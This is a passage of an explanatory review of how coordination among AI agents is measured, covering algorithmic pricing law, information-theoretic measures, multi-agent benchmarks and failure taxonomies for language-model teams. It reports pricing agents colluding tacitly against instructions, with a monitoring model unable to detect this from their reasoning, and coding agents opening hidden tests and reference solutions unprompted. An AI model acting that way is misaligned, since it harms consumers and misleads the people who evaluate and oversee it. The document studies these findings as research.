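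The two definitions of coordination reappear in the terms these researchers use for their results. Fish and colleagues define "algorithmic collusion" broadly by its outcome, as learning algorithms producing prices above the competitive level although no human designed them to. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term because "collusion" has a specific meaning in competition law.

### The legal position in 2025 and 2026

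Most of the recent American cases concern software that several competitors share. In November 2025, the Justice Department settled with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to Glad, RealPage may use only rental data at least twelve months old and must accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement restricts the flow of private data between competitors but does not ban pricing algorithms.

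Two federal appeals courts have reached different results about hotels that used pricing software from the same company, Cendyn. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas hotels in August 2025, while the Third Circuit revived one against Atlantic City hotels on July 29, 2026 (Paul, Weiss, *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels*). According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the Third Circuit relied on the complaint's allegations that the hotels gave the platform current, non-public prices and occupancy figures, understood that their competitors did the same, and followed its recommendations at a very high rate.

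Holland & Knight (2026) sees a consensus emerging from such rulings that a claim of agreement among competitors can go forward if they knowingly pool sensitive private data through the software, but will probably fail if they don't. The Third Circuit decided only that the case could proceed, not that the hotels had fixed prices. In a criminal case, prosecutors would have to prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt, and as of May 2026 no court had tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools*.

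Prosecutors look for intention in people, not in the software. In Glad's words, "intent travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system." This approach works reasonably well for shared software, where managers know what data they hand over. It works less well for the agents that Fish and colleagues tested, which pooled no private data and responded only to prices that both could see. Firms that used such agents in good faith might not know that the agents were keeping prices high. Under the emerging test, a claim that these firms had an agreement would probably fail, even if their customers paid cartel prices.

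Some states have tried to go further. California passed a law in 2025 that protects plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy. New York restricted algorithmic rent-setting, but PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) reported in November that a federal court had blocked part of the law.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes certifying pricing agents by how they behave in simulated markets instead of searching for intent. In its experiments, agents based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 colluded tacitly even when instructed not to. The researchers could also steer the agents towards extreme collusion or strong competition, and another language model could not detect this from the agents' written reasoning. If that holds for other models, a court could read the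 firm's instructions and the agent's reasoning and still miss the collusion.

Critics can reply that this would hold machines to a stricter standard than executives, who may lawfully watch a rival's prices and respond. The paper answers that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it difficult, not because it is harmless. This answer is strong only if agents can easily collude tacitly in real markets, and the results of Keppo and colleagues make that doubtful for markets with many sellers or with sellers that differ greatly from one another.

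Critics can also object that high prices often have innocent causes, such as high costs. This is a serious problem for a court judging a real market, because nobody knows exactly what the competitive price would be. In a simulation, the tester can calculate that price. But Bichler and colleagues found that prices depended on what history the agents saw, how often they acted and whom they faced, so a certificate for the model alone would be weak evidence of the prices it would set in a shop.

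## Coordination as statistical dependence between agents

A tester who has only a log of what the agents did can still measure how strongly their actions depend on one another. The usual measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For the actions *X* and *Y* of two agents, the formula is

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ]

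where the sum covers every pair of actions and *p* stands for how often each action or pair occurs. The result is in bits, and learning the outcome of a fair coin toss gives one bit. Correlation mainly picks up straight-line relationships, but mutual information is zero only if the variables are completely independent, as Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, point out. It also gives a scale, which "managing dependencies" does not, and the tester does not need to know anybody's intentions.

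### One bit without coordination, and coordination without a bit

Suppose a single timer controls the two delivery robots at the door. At each tick, one goes through and the other waits, and at the next tick they swap. In a long log, "first goes, second waits" makes up half the entries and "first waits, second goes" the other half. Each robot goes half the time, so for both entries the fraction in the brackets is ½ / (½ × ½) = 2, and log₂ 2 = 1. The mutual information is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit, the highest possible value for two yes-or-no choices, even though neither robot responds to the other.

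Suppose two robots meet in corridors and both always keep right. Every entry in the log is "right, right", so that pair has a probability of 1, and the mutual information is log₂ 1 = 0 bits, although the convention works perfectly. Each robot's action is already certain, so observing the other robot can't reduce any uncertainty about it. If the tester pooled logs from many buildings, and both robots kept left in half of them, the mutual information would rise to 1 bit without any robot behaving differently.

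### Common causes and interventions

The timer is a common cause of both robots' actions. A tester who knows about it can analyse odd and even ticks separately, and the mutual information then drops to zero. The tester cannot make this correction for a common cause that nobody recorded.

A better test is to make the first robot go or wait at random. Its actions then no longer depend on the timer, so if the second robot's actions still vary with them, the first must be influencing the second. The timer robots would fail this test, while robots that negotiate by radio would pass. Robots under a central scheduler might also pass, if the scheduler notices that the first robot is waiting and sends the second instead, so the test does not show that the influence is direct. It also doesn't help with the keep-right robots, because if the tester forces one to the left, the other carries on and they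 collide.

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou et al., 2018) used this idea to train game-playing agents. It compared how an agent responded to another's actual action with how it would have responded, on average, to the actions the other could have taken. Suppose the second robot goes with probability 0.9 if the first waits and 0.1 if the first goes, and the first does each half the time. Someone who ignored the first robot would expect the second to go half the time. When the first robot waits, its influence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between these two predictions: 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. Averaged over many situations, this equals the mutual information between the agents' actions given the situation. Jaques and colleagues could rule out common causes because they had built the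 agents and could hold fixed everything the second agent saw and remembered. A tester can rarely do that with people or another company's robots.

In two games, agents rewarded for influencing other agents collected more apples as a group than standard agents did. In one run, an agent learned to move only when pursuing an apple, so another agent could infer from its movement that an apple was out of view. In a second experiment, where agents could send messages, messages and actions shared a lot of information only at moments of high influence. An agent's influence was above its own average in less than 10% of time steps, so a tester who averaged over the whole log might have missed the coordination.

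Jaques and colleagues call influence "arguably necessary for coordination", but the keep-right robots are a counterexample, at least once their rule is in place. They also concede that influence may be non-cooperative, and mention a video-game adversary that other researchers designed to maximise its influence over the player's next state. It mostly stayed close to the player. Later work changed what the reward measures. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) rewards influence on another agent's next state instead of its next action. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) objects that the original method rewards influence whether or not it benefits anyone, and has each agent maximise control over its own future instead.

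### Synergy and the exclusive-or

Measures that compare agents two at a time can miss information that exists only in a combination of variables. In the driving game from the previous section, for example, each driver might toss a fair coin to choose between keeping left (0) and keeping right (1). They crash if their choices differ, so the crash is the exclusive-or of the two choices.

| First driver | Second driver | Crash? |
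|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | No |

Knowing only one driver's choice leaves the chance of a crash at 50%, so each choice alone gives 0 bits of information about the crash. Together, the two choices determine whether there is a crash, so they give 1 bit. Synergy is information that several variables carry jointly but none carries alone. Liardi and colleagues compare it to an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it. If both letters contained the same unencrypted message, the information would be redundant.

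Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to separate these cases, called partial information decomposition. It splits the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts: redundant information (available from either source), information unique to the first, information unique to the second, and synergy. The parts must satisfy three equations:

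- information from the first source = redundant + unique to the first
- information from the second source = redundant + unique to the second
- information from both together = redundant + both unique parts + synergy

Mutual information supplies the left-hand sides of the three equations, but there are four unknowns, so one part, usually redundancy, needs its own definition. Williams and Beer found the smallest amount of information that any source gives about each possible outcome of the target, then averaged these minimums. A simpler rule, minimum mutual information, sets redundancy equal to the mutual information of the less informative source. In the driving game, each source alone gives 0 bits, so under either rule the redundant and unique parts are zero and the synergy is 1 bit.

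For two sources, an older measure called interaction information equals synergy minus redundancy. A system with one bit of each therefore scores zero, the same as a system with neither. The decomposition distinguishes these systems because it measures synergy and redundancy separately.

*Reconciling emergences* (2020), by Fernando Rosas and colleagues, used the decomposition to define emergence, with the parts of a system at one moment as the sources and the system's future as the target. Roughly, a feature of the whole is emergent if it helps predict that future in a way that no individual part does. Erik Hoel's earlier approach first required a suitable way of grouping a system's fine details into larger units, as *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) explains. The newer definition needs only data on the parts. But when those data come from observation alone, "causal" emergence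 means only that one thing predicts another.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these ideas to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, see one another's guesses or find out the group's size. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too high" by cutting their guesses equally, the total drops too far, and then they all raise their guesses again. To escape this cycle, some agents have to respond differently from others. Human groups often do this by settling into different roles.

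Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended repeatedly guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt added an invented identity for each agent, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. Riedl calls this the theory-of-mind condition, after the psychology term for reasoning about other minds.

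Before computing anything, Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess and sorted the results into two bins, high and low. The group-level signal was the group's error, meaning the total minus the target. Three measures used these data:

- Emergence capacity is the synergy in two agents' current guesses about their joint next guesses. Riedl took the median over all pairs in the group.
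- The practical criterion is how much the group's current error reveals about its next error, minus the sum of what each agent's guess reveals about it.
- The coalition test measures how much three agents' guesses jointly reveal about the next error, and how much they add to the best pair among them.

A fourth test used an ordinary statistical model to check whether some agents consistently guessed higher than others or changed their guesses at different rates.

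Such measures are often above zero by chance, so Riedl compared them with values from shuffled data. One shuffle swapped guesses among the agents within each round, which destroyed any stable roles. Another rearranged short blocks of rounds, which disrupted the agents' coupling over time. Riedl also removed trends from the data and, in some checks, used a baseline of simulated agents that all followed the midpoint strategy.

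| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Practical criterion above baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes, but weakest (*p* = 0.02) |
| Three agents' guesses predict the next group error | No | No | Yes |
| Stable differences between agents | Fewest groups | More | Most |

Riedl concludes that all three conditions show emergence, but that only the theory-of-mind prompt produces groups with both distinct roles and a shared direction. The evidence for emergence under the practical criterion depends on pooling the groups. The pooled result was highly significant, but only about 3.5% of groups passed individually at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce.

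The theory-of-mind groups also had the weakest evidence of synergy on the first two measures. They stood out because their guesses predicted the group's next error, and a third agent added almost nothing to the best pair. Riedl accepts that this stability comes from agents aligning in pairs. The groups that look most coordinated therefore seem to rely largely on redundancy.

The three prompts did not lead to significantly different success rates, so Riedl tested whether synergy and redundancy predicted which groups succeeded. Riedl measured both over the first ten rounds so that slow groups would not have more time to build them up. About 23% of groups had finished by then, and Riedl reweighted the others to compensate. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but they did in combination (an interaction coefficient of 0.24, *p* = 0.014), with each increasing the other's benefit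 by about 27%. This fits the idea that a team needs both a common goal and different contributions. The result is a correlation, because Riedl randomised the prompts and not the synergy. An analysis of whether the theory-of-mind prompt raised success by raising synergy fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.053).

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Three of them (Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3) solved the game in 51% to 75% of groups, depending on the model and prompt, and showed signs of emergence on most tests. With Gemini and Qwen3, the persona prompt led to more successes than the theory-of-mind prompt. Qwen3 agents sometimes got stuck in loops reasoning about what the others were doing, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept changing their answer.

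### The case for grounding claims of emergence

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, later argued that the whole field should adopt this approach. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" for several different things, including interactions inside a neural network, gains from combining agents, and people doing better with an AI's help.
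2. Without a common criterion, nobody can compare these claims or properly dispute them.
3. All of them imply that the whole has something its parts lack separately, and information decomposition distinguishes this from mere overlap between the parts.
4. So a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

The second premise seems right. La Malfa and colleagues found that most papers that mention emergent behaviour in groups of language models had no clear metric for it, and this criterion would at least give critics something to check. The third premise is more doubtful, because researchers have to choose the parts and the outcome before they can compute synergy. Riedl and Rosas accept that the theory does not determine these choices, the timescale or the redundancy measure. They propose reporting guidelines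 under which researchers would state each choice, try alternatives, and first test their software on systems with known answers, such as the exclusive-or.

They also expect the objection that simpler measures would do. They agree that such measures are useful and offer the decomposition mainly as a theory of what those measures capture. This position is easier to defend but weaker, since a researcher could adopt the vocabulary without ever computing a decomposition.

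### Nineteen measures of redundancy

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposed approaches to the decomposition and find no consensus on which is best. The choice of approach can determine whether there is any synergy. Suppose two robots in different cities each toss a coin in the morning to choose a direction and keep that direction all afternoon. The sources are the two morning directions, and the target is the pair of afternoon directions. Each source gives 1 bit about the target, and together they give 2 bits.

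| Redundancy measure | Redundant | Unique to each robot | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer's, or minimum mutual information | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Shared exclusions | 0.415 bits | 0.585 bits | 0.415 bits |
| BROJA (named after its proposers' initials) | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

BROJA's result of zero redundancy seems intuitive because the robots are independent of each other. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) was an early critique of Williams and Beer's measure, which is usually criticized for confusing the same *amount* of information with the same information. But Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* that redundancy need not be zero here if it means what several agents know in common.

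Riedl's test of emergence capacity has the same form as this example, because its target is a pair's joint next guesses. It also uses Williams and Beer's measure, with minimum mutual information as a check. Two agents that ignored each other but tended to repeat themselves could therefore show synergy. Shuffling and removing trends should screen out some of this synergy, but minimum mutual information is a weak check because both measures are wrong in the same way in the robot example. Riedl and Rosas now advise using a second measure from a different family, one "able to disagree with the first".

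When minimum mutual information overestimates the redundancy between two sources, it overestimates synergy by the same amount, because the three equations imply that synergy equals the joint information, minus what each source gives alone, plus redundancy. Riedl calls the measure conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy, but with two sources this tendency makes it less conservative about synergy. A better check would be to pair agents from different groups, which cannot have interacted, and see whether they score zero.

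A better measure may not settle the dispute. Matthias and colleagues proved that no decomposition can have all three of these properties of ordinary mutual information: no part is negative, information about a compound target can be added up one component at a time, and relabelling the outcomes changes nothing. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) goes further and argues that, with three or more sources, synergy is incompatible with the assumption that the parts add up to the total. Riedl and Rosas accept that no measure is best for every purpose, but reply that many measures agree in practice. That gives some reassurance to a researcher who has checked several measures, but it would not help a regulator who needs one number that two companies cannot dispute.

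### Bins, short records and the choice of signal

Estimates of information from short records are usually too high, because chance patterns look like real ones. A pair's current and next guesses can combine in 16 ways with two bins and 81 ways with three. A group that finishes in 15 rounds provides only 14 transitions from one round to the next, too few to show every combination even with two bins. Riedl corrects for this bias in several ways, but the results still change with the method.

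When Riedl used three bins and removed trends over time, emergence capacity was significant in the plain and persona conditions but not in the theory-of-mind condition (*p* = 0.991). When Riedl instead used the simulated midpoint agents as the baseline, only the theory-of-mind condition was significant (*p* = 0.025). Riedl regards the second baseline as stricter and attributes the first result to sparse data. This may be correct, but a researcher who used only one baseline could have published either conclusion, depending on which they chose.

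The practical criterion also depends on the group-level signal. Suppose ten robots move in perfect step, and any one robot's current state gives 1 bit about what the group will do next. The group's own state gives the same 1 bit, and the criterion subtracts 1 bit for each robot, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9. For this reason, Riedl and Rosas treat a negative score as inconclusive. If a safety inspector at the delivery robots' door used collisions as the signal, which would be a natural choice, the signal would never vary in a month without any. Every measure in this family would then be zero, whether the robots negotiate, follow timers or rarely meet.

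### Synergy without a goal

The choices of the two drivers who toss coins carry 1 bit of synergy about whether they crash, an outcome that matters for the task, yet the drivers crash half the time. If both keep right, the crashes stop and the synergy falls to zero. The synergy here comes from the rules of the game, which make the result depend on both choices, and it is highest when the drivers do not coordinate at all.

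Riedl and Rosas could answer that they offer synergy as a necessary condition for emergence, not as a definition of good teamwork. Their tests also measure how well the present predicts the future, so drivers who toss a new coin each time would score zero. Both replies are fair, but synergy still isn't a sign of success. In Riedl's experiments, the plain groups showed synergy although three agents' guesses did not predict the group's next error. Groups of the small model Llama 3.1 8B passed the pooled test of emergence capacity, yet at most 14% of them found the number under any prompt, and most of the rest kept alternating between guesses that were too high and too low.

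## Coordination as benchmarks of AI teams measure it

Most benchmarks of AI teams start by measuring task success, because a team can score highly on measures of dependence and still fail at its task. They set a task that seems to need coordination and treat a high score as evidence that the agents coordinated. Some newer benchmarks also record how the agents interact, or have annotators label what went wrong in failed runs.

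### Winning battles by the clock

For several years, perhaps the most popular test for teams of learning agents was the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of 14 small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one army unit, sees only its surroundings and cannot send messages. The game's built-in AI controls the enemy units, and the team's score is the share of battles it wins. Winning appears to take teamwork. For example, units do better if they all attack the same enemy until it dies before attacking another. By 2022, the best training methods won almost every battle in most scenarios.

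In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained teams whose agents could see only their own identity number and the time step. These agents could not react to the enemy or to one another, so they could only play back a sequence of moves. They won as often as agents with normal vision in several scenarios, and failed to learn a good strategy in only four. This was possible because each scenario always began with the same units in the same positions.

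These blind teams resemble version D of the delivery robots, where preset timers keep the robots apart. The teams are still coordinated by Malone and Crowston's definition, because training has given them a schedule that manages their dependencies. But a high SMAC score doesn't show that the agents adapt to one another.

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, had already cast doubt on SMAC in a different way. Many leading methods trained agents with information about the whole battlefield. In independent learning, each agent learns from its own observations and treats its teammates as part of the environment. On a hard map called *corridor*, independent learners won 80% of battles, while an early version of a similar method that used whole-battlefield information won none. (The independent learners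 did share network weights, so they were not fully separate.)

The independent learners' success is weaker evidence against SMAC than the blind teams' results, because agents that trained independently can still watch their teammates and adjust to them during battle. Independent learners did well on three of the four maps that the blind teams could not learn, including *corridor*. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that the battles let a team break one difficult simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones.

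Ellis and colleagues' replacement, SMACv2, randomises the units and their starting positions, and no blind team learned a good strategy on any of its maps. In an optional variant, only the first agent to see an enemy can be sure of seeing it later, so agents have to reveal the enemy's position through their behaviour. Existing methods struggled with this variant, although they nearly solved some of its maps when every agent could see the enemies.

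It is less clear whether the redesign made agents depend more on one another's information. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained teams in 37 scenarios from several benchmarks, including a faster reimplementation of SMAC. They measured how much one agent's history helps predict a teammate's action beyond what the teammate's own history predicts. They detected this kind of private information in 6 of 9 old-style maps and 2 of 3 new-style ones, the same proportion, though three maps are too few for a firm comparison. Agents with memory did significantly better than agents without it in only 16 of the 37 scenarios.

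Tessera and colleagues also used two measures of coordination. The first, action coupling, is the mutual information between two agents' actions at the same moment, given what both currently see. The second, influence over time, is how much an agent's past helps predict a teammate's next action. Action coupling appeared in 24 scenarios and influence over time in 30, but often not in the same ones. None of the three new-style SMAC maps showed action coupling, while two showed influence over time. In the original version of the cooking game Overcooked, all five kitchens showed action coupling, but only two showed influence over time.

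These counts are probably too high, because a scenario passed if the measure exceeded the average for shuffled data for even one agent under one training method. Unrelated actions would pass a single such comparison about half the time, so the failures are more informative than the passes. Tessera and colleagues warn that the measures show statistical dependence rather than causes, and that a different training method might give the same scenario a different profile.

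A score based on deliveries and collisions would give full marks to all five versions of the robots at the door. Random delays, the equivalent of SMACv2's random starts, would reveal that version D relies on timers and might reveal that the robots in version E have been lucky with traffic. They would not distinguish between robots that negotiate (A), robots that follow a fixed rule (B) and robots directed by a scheduler (C).

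### Success with unfamiliar partners

Agents trained together, a method known as self-play, may succeed through conventions that no other agents share. Cross-play tests for this by pairing agents from separate training runs. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that avoid collisions by swerving left or right. Each training run settles on one side at random, so robots trained together never crash into each other, but robots from different runs crash half the time.

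Researchers have mostly run such tests in two games. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and must rely on their partners' clues. In Overcooked, cooks share a kitchen and must avoid getting in each other's way. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) argues that Hanabi requires agents to attend to the clues but does not adequately test whether they can reason about a partner over time.

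In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues defined the aim more precisely as "zero-shot coordination". They wanted a training method whose agents work well with independently trained partners at the first meeting. The designers may agree on a training algorithm but not on labels, so they cannot arrange for their agents to "pull lever 3". In a simple example, two players each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine. Two separately trained players then match only one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11. If both pull the tenth lever, they get 0.9 every time. The tenth lever works like one of Schelling's focal points, except that it stands out because of its reward rather than anything the players know about the world.

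Hu and colleagues' algorithm, other-play, finds the odd lever by training agents to play well with partners whose labels have been shuffled. Treutlein and colleagues showed that other-play can fail in a game with two identical levers and two rounds. In each round, the players get 1 for matching and −1 for not matching, then see each other's choice. They can only guess in the first round. If they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch, and either plan guarantees a second match. If they miss, they guess again. Both plans earn 0.5 on average over the two rounds, so other-play rates them equally, and separate training runs may learn different ones. If one player repeats after a match and the other switches, they average −0.5, because every first-round match is followed by a miss.

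Treutlein and colleagues then fixed the algorithm with an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. A randomly generated function, the same for everyone, scores the tied plans, and each designer picks the plan with the highest score. They proved that this is optimal under a formal version of Hu and colleagues' definition. They concluded that the definition was wrong, because zero-shot coordination was supposed to work without an arbitrary rule agreed in advance.

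Treutlein and colleagues proposed that designers should be allowed to share high-level ideas for an algorithm, but not random seeds, parameters or code. A shared preference for simple plans, such as repeating what worked, might be acceptable. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, so a tester using their definition could not always tell whether two designers had broken the rules. Other-play's coordination problem may also matter outside toy games. In Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, its cross-play score was 8 points below its self-play score, and they suspect that the gap comes partly from the algorithm, not just from poor training.

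Newer benchmarks try to make cross-play a purer test of coordination. An agent may fail with a new partner only because the partner leads it into situations it never met in training. *OvercookedV2* (2025) adds kitchens where experience of more situations is not enough, and reports that coordinating with new partners in them remains an open problem. It also hides information from some cooks. Tessera and colleagues found that private information helped predict teammates' actions in 9 of 11 *OvercookedV2* kitchens, compared with 1 of 5 in the original game, so this redesign seems to have worked as intended.

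In the door example, cross-play would mean replacing one robot with a robot from another building. In version A, the newcomer's radio might use a different protocol. In version B, the newcomer might follow the rule "south first", and then both robots would go or both would wait. Version C would still work if the newcomer obeyed the scheduler. Version E would probably work too, because its robots rarely meet and so hardly depend on each other. A good cross-play score is therefore evidence of coordination only if the test makes the partners depend on each other.

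### Recording who talks to whom

Language-model agents leave detailed logs, so a tester can also examine how a team worked. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) proposes auditing such teams through a graph of events over time. The events include creating a sub-agent, delegating work, sending a message, combining results and deciding to stop.

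Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, drew this kind of graph for 1,902 programming runs by teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents. Agents and files are points, and each message, file write or file read is an arrow with a time and a cost. In one task, the agents each held part of the specification of a single function and had to pool what they knew. In the other, they owned successive steps of a calculation and had to agree on how the output of one step would feed the next.

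| Agents | Messages per run, pooled specification | Messages per run, sixteen-step chain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.1 | – |
| 4 | 28.5 | 21.4 |
| 8 | 71.3 | 47.0 |
| 16 | – | 46.8 |

If every agent has to talk to every other, messages should grow roughly with the square of team size. Message counts grew at close to this rate at first, but much of the growth consisted of introductions. Each agent sent each teammate about three messages in teams of two, but an average of only 1.27 in teams of eight. On the long chain, growth stopped between eight and sixteen agents because agents switched from messaging individuals to addressing the whole team. Sixteen agents is still a small team by industrial standards, since the Chinese company Moonshot has, according to Zhang, reported teams of up to 300 sub-agents.

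The number of messages sent is a poor guide to how much an agent contributes or how well its team does. In the eight-agent teams where only four agents received part of the specification, the other four sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask for everything. In a later set of runs, Destefanis and Aste planted a contradiction between two agents' instructions. Teams that could choose how to communicate averaged 134 messages and teams that had to coordinate through shared files averaged 26, but both succeeded in about 80% of runs.

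Destefanis and Aste told one agent in some teams that it was the coordinator, but this did not change the shape of the network or concentrate messages around that agent. In the runs with the planted contradiction, about three-quarters of teams succeeded whether or not they had a coordinator. The other agents' prompts did not mention the role, so this is evidence only about giving an agent the title, without real control over who does what.

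The most instructive failure came from rounding in an eight-step invoice calculation. Teams of two and four agents completed the task correctly in nine runs out of ten, but teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten. The agent that computed the tax had instructions to pass on an unrounded figure, and the agent that formatted the invoices had instructions to round once at the end. The two instructions together specified how to round, but neither agent had both. In the smaller teams, one agent handled both steps. The eight-agent teams discussed rounding in every run and sent more messages than the four-agent teams, but never agreed on what to do.

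This counts against any definition that equates coordination with communication. The graph alone also could not identify the cause. It shows that the two steps had different owners, but so did every other pair of neighbouring steps, and none of those pairs caused the failure. Destefanis and Aste found the cause by reading the specification and the transcripts.

Run records can still show behavior that a success score does not. In 234 of the main runs, agents opened the hidden tests that would grade their work, although no prompt had suggested it, and in 77 they read the reference solution. When Destefanis and Aste repeated part of the study with decoys in place of the real files, agents opened the decoy test file in 80% of runs. A benchmark that reported only passes and failures could have credited some of these teams with coordination when they had copied the answer.

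### Exchanging information without combining it

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, tested whether agents can use the information they exchange. They divided the data for 30 computing problems among teams of 2 to 100 agents, and counted a run as a success only if every agent submitted the correct answer. Across 1,620 experiments, the best of three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average success rate of 36.9%. Newer models would probably do better, so the pattern of failure matters more than the success rate.

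The teams often organised themselves sensibly. When 20 agents had to find the largest number in the data, they sent nearly all their messages to one agent, which is close to the ideal arrangement. When they had to sort a list, nearly all of them messaged one another, as sorting requires. But teams succeeded only 12% of the time on sorting and similar problems, and no team of 50 or more agents solved one.

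Liu and colleagues conclude that agents gather enough information but cannot combine it. They cite DeepSeek-V3.1's average scores on the simplest problems, which were 88% for partial correctness but only 62% for success. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because partial correctness on those problems is the share of agents whose answers fall within a tolerance of the right one. A hundred-agent team in which twelve agents gave up early would score 88% on partial correctness and still fail, even if the other 88 had combined the information perfectly.

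Their analysis of logs is more direct. In 28.6% of the runs they classified, agents had received all the data and still computed the wrong answer; in one such run, they submitted 619 instead of 620. In 37.2%, an agent submitted before hearing from enough teammates, and in 29.9%, agents gave different final answers. A run could have several of these faults. Agents therefore often fail to wait for information, and often fail to combine it correctly once they have it. These figures don't show whether one agent would do better with the same total computation.

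In the door example, a message log would show the two robots exchanging messages in version A. In version C, it would show a hub, with both robots connected only to the scheduler. In versions B, D and E, the log would be empty. The log therefore distinguishes more versions than the success score does, but it cannot distinguish B, D and E from one another.

### Labelling failures

When a team fails, an annotator can read the log and classify what went wrong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known scheme, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). It has 14 kinds of failure in three categories: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the results. The October 2025 version covers 1,642 logs from seven software frameworks.

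Cemri and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two annotators who agree on 94% of cases, and would agree on 50% by chance, have a kappa of 0.88. The human annotators of MAST reached this value. A language model that applied the same labels reached 0.77, and agreement was 0.79 on systems that were not used to build the taxonomy. All three values are high by the usual standards.

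Misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3% of the failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists its six kinds with their shares.

| Kind of misalignment | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| An agent's actions contradict its stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| An agent drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| An agent goes ahead without asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| An agent restarts the conversation inappropriately | 2.2% |
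| An agent ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| An agent withholds relevant information | 0.8% |

The largest share belongs to a fault that a single agent could have when working alone. The classification is arguably defensible, since teammates may rely on the stated reasoning and be misled by it. But the two faults that most clearly need a second agent, ignoring input and withholding information, make up only 2.7% of failures, so 32.3% is not the share of failures that better coordination would prevent.

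Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, looked for examples of agents failing to track what a partner knew or intended. They began with 423 logs that carried a misalignment label, but 258 of these came from mathematics problems where the partner was a program that only executed code, so there was no teammate to misunderstand. They then coded 242 logs from other frameworks, including some outside the original sample, and found a clear failure to take account of a partner in only 39.

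The other 203 labels may still be correct, because Ishfaq and Melo also required each log to support a clear question with a clear answer, and two agents can coordinate badly without either being mistaken about what the other knows. Most of the 242 logs came from one framework, MetaGPT. Still, the result shows that annotators can apply a label consistently even if its name suggests something narrower than what it covers.

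The categories can also shift with the sample and the reader. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports an earlier breakdown in which misalignment caused about 37% of failures. When Nechepurenko and Shuvalov applied MAST to teams that forecast the outcomes of prediction markets, they found one failure that did not fit any single kind, in which the agents' efforts to reach a consensus pulled their forecast towards the midpoint. The nearest match was 2.4, which they describe as agents interpreting the same target differently, whereas *Think Locally, Explain Globally* lists 2.4 as withholding information. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a rival taxonomy, based on multi-round discussions that ended in a wrong answer, and allows more than one label per failure because causes can interact.

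One label would not be enough for the rounding failure. The designer split a convention between two agents, the agents did not reconcile their halves, and nobody checked the result against the whole specification. An annotator could reasonably put the failure in any of MAST's three categories.

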